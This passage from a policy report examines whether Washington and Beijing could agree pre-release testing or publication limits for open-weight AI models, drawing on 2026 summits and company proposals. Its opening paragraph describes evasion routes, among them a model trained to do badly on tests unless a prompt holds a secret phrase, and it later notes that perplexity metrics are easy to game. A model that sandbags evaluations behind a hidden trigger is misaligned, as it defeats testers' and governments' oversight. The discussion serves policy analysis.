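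Developers could also disguise a release. They could publish a model just below the ceiling and let others train it past the limit. Further training can make a model much more capable. It nearly tripled Kimi K3's score on Moonshot's exploit test before the company removed the security material. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests unless a prompt contained a secret phrase, or pass the weights to a foreign company that released them under a new name. Outsiders sometimes identify a renamed model, as they did with Cursor's Composer 2, but only after the product is public.

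### What testing before release would need

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so the two countries would have to check models before release, using tests they both accepted. If the countries published the test questions, developers could train on them, and good tests of bioweapons knowledge or hacking skill are sensitive. Each country could keep some of its tests secret and run them on the other's models, but a developer whose model failed could then claim that the other country's government had rigged the result.

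Testers would also need the weights, because they have to fine-tune an open model to find out what an attacker could make it do. A developer that plans to publish gives up little by sharing the weights early if the model passes, since everyone will have them within weeks. But if the model fails, a foreign government may hold a copy of a valuable secret. Testers could instead work at a secure site in the developer's country and leave without the weights, though the developer's government would still learn something about their tests.

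Each side will trust its own evaluators most, so an agreement could require both countries' testers to approve a model. If each team independently missed one dangerous model in five, only one in 25 would get past both. The improvement would be smaller if both teams used the same methods and missed the same models. Requiring two approvals would also let either government block a rival's harmless model for commercial reasons, so the agreement would need a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal them.

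The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, before its weights came out, but they had only 11 days and limited access. A common waiting period would give testers more time. Clark describes a plan by Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, under which American developers would give a new standards body access to models up to 30 days before release. Hassabis would start with voluntary tests, make them compulsory once they worked, and use the system as a starting point for international standards. If Moonshot had waited 30 days after launching Kimi K3, it would have published the weights on 15 August instead of 27 July.

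The penalty for publishing without approval would have to outweigh what the developer gained from the release. A fine might be enough to deter a company with assets and customers in both countries, but it would do little to deter a start-up that sells mostly at home unless the start-up's own government collected the money.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned talks the first of their kind under the Trump administration.

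At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The announcement from China's state news agency, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), used "artificial intelligence" instead.

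Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would call for a warning. Barrett gives an example of a duty to report that was too narrow. China concealed the SARS outbreak in its early weeks, but it had no legal duty to tell anyone because the international health rules of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. An AI channel could fail in the same way if, say, neither side had to report the theft of a model's weights.

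In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to create new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for coordination against AI's security risks so that the technology always remains under human control. Trump proposed closer cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) reports that earlier that day Trump had promised other Pacific leaders he would oppose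 "globalist" efforts to regulate AI.

None of these announcements mentions limits on publishing weights. The two countries may also mean different things by "control". Webster cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's point that when Xi warned in July against losing control of AI, the phrase covered more than a system escaping its operators. The next step seems most likely to concern testing. In the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

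Countries are unlikely to agree on a common limit through China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. Cheung and Wang say access to models is the main thing it offers developing countries, and a limit would reduce that access. A limit would also create a problem for countries that now rely on Chinese weights, and the organisation could help by arranging hosted access for them.

### Whether companies' proposals cover open weights

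On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They worried that companies under competitive pressure would use AI to speed up AI research. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

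OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, calling for AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. These limits apply to building powerful models, whereas a ceiling on open models restricts who may have them.

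The effect of a common limit on open-weight models would depend on who signed. If only closed developers did, they might have to pause at the limit while open developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai caught up. If open developers signed too, the requirement to show adequate safeguards could cap how capable open models become, because a developer can hardly show that its safeguards are adequate when users can remove them.

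As a yardstick, Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, its perplexity over N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Anyone with an open model's weights can calculate it, but outsiders usually have to rely on the developer for a closed model's figure.

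Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The objection is especially serious for open models. The further training that made Kimi K3 so much better at hacking was practice at tasks and other post-training, which need not make a model better at predicting ordinary text. A model could therefore score the same against a perplexity ceiling before and after that training. Kaplan's reply does not address who may publish weights.

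### A treaty or parallel rules

A treaty could provide everything that testing requires, including common tests, access for inspectors and agreed penalties, but it would take a long time. The US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority, and American courts could still strike down a ban on publication if the ban violated the First Amendment. Barrett stresses that countries are free to stay out of treaties, and that negotiators often weaken the terms to get them to join.

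Alternatively, each country could pass its own rule for its own reasons. The United States might act out of fear of cyberattacks, and China to keep foreign companies from using its best technology. The rules would not require joint inspectors, since each government could watch what the other's companies published. Either government could also announce that it would suspend its rule if the other's developers published models above the same ceiling, which would reproduce the Great Lakes bargain without a treaty.

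Two countries can use the same compute threshold without having a common limit on open models. California's SB 53 and China's draft export list both set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but California requires disclosure above it, while China proposes a licence that open releases would get automatically. A developer could comply with both and still publish any model. Even rules that did forbid publication could diverge. If one country cut its threshold threefold each year to keep up with better algorithms and the other did not, the two thresholds would differ ninefold after two years. Either government could also drop its rule at any time without breaking a commitment to the other.

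A treaty would suit a permanent ceiling, because the ceiling is useless once one side abandons it. Parallel rules would be good enough for a waiting period, because a lapse by one side would shorten testing only for the models released before the other side noticed.

### The case that rivalry rules out both

Sceptics think neither will happen. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that strategic competition was unchanged, and expected further talks to manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was getting ahead, and would tighten its controls anyway (Asia Times, 2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese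 companies. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new chip restrictions among the strains on the improved relationship.

Sceptics argue that each government sees AI as a source of national power and will not let a rival slow it down. Inspections add to this reluctance because they reveal secrets. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defend the talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that defence too, which gives them a reason to be wary of the talks. Open weights also help China compete, since free models undercut the prices of American closed ones.

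After the May summit, however, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while they were rivals. The sceptics' argument is also much stronger against limits on training than against limits on publishing weights. A government that wants the most powerful AI for its army can still use it while keeping the weights secret, and it stops giving its rival a copy. Rivalry could therefore lead both countries to restrict open releases even if they do not trust each other.

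That kind of restraint would last only while each government thought it gained more from keeping models secret than from the influence abroad that publishing them brings. Beijing now gains more from publishing, and the Trump administration opposes new AI restrictions in general. A common limit is unlikely while both positions hold. Shared tests for biological danger, with a few weeks' wait before publication, would require less of both governments and fit the subject Bessent says they expect to discuss.
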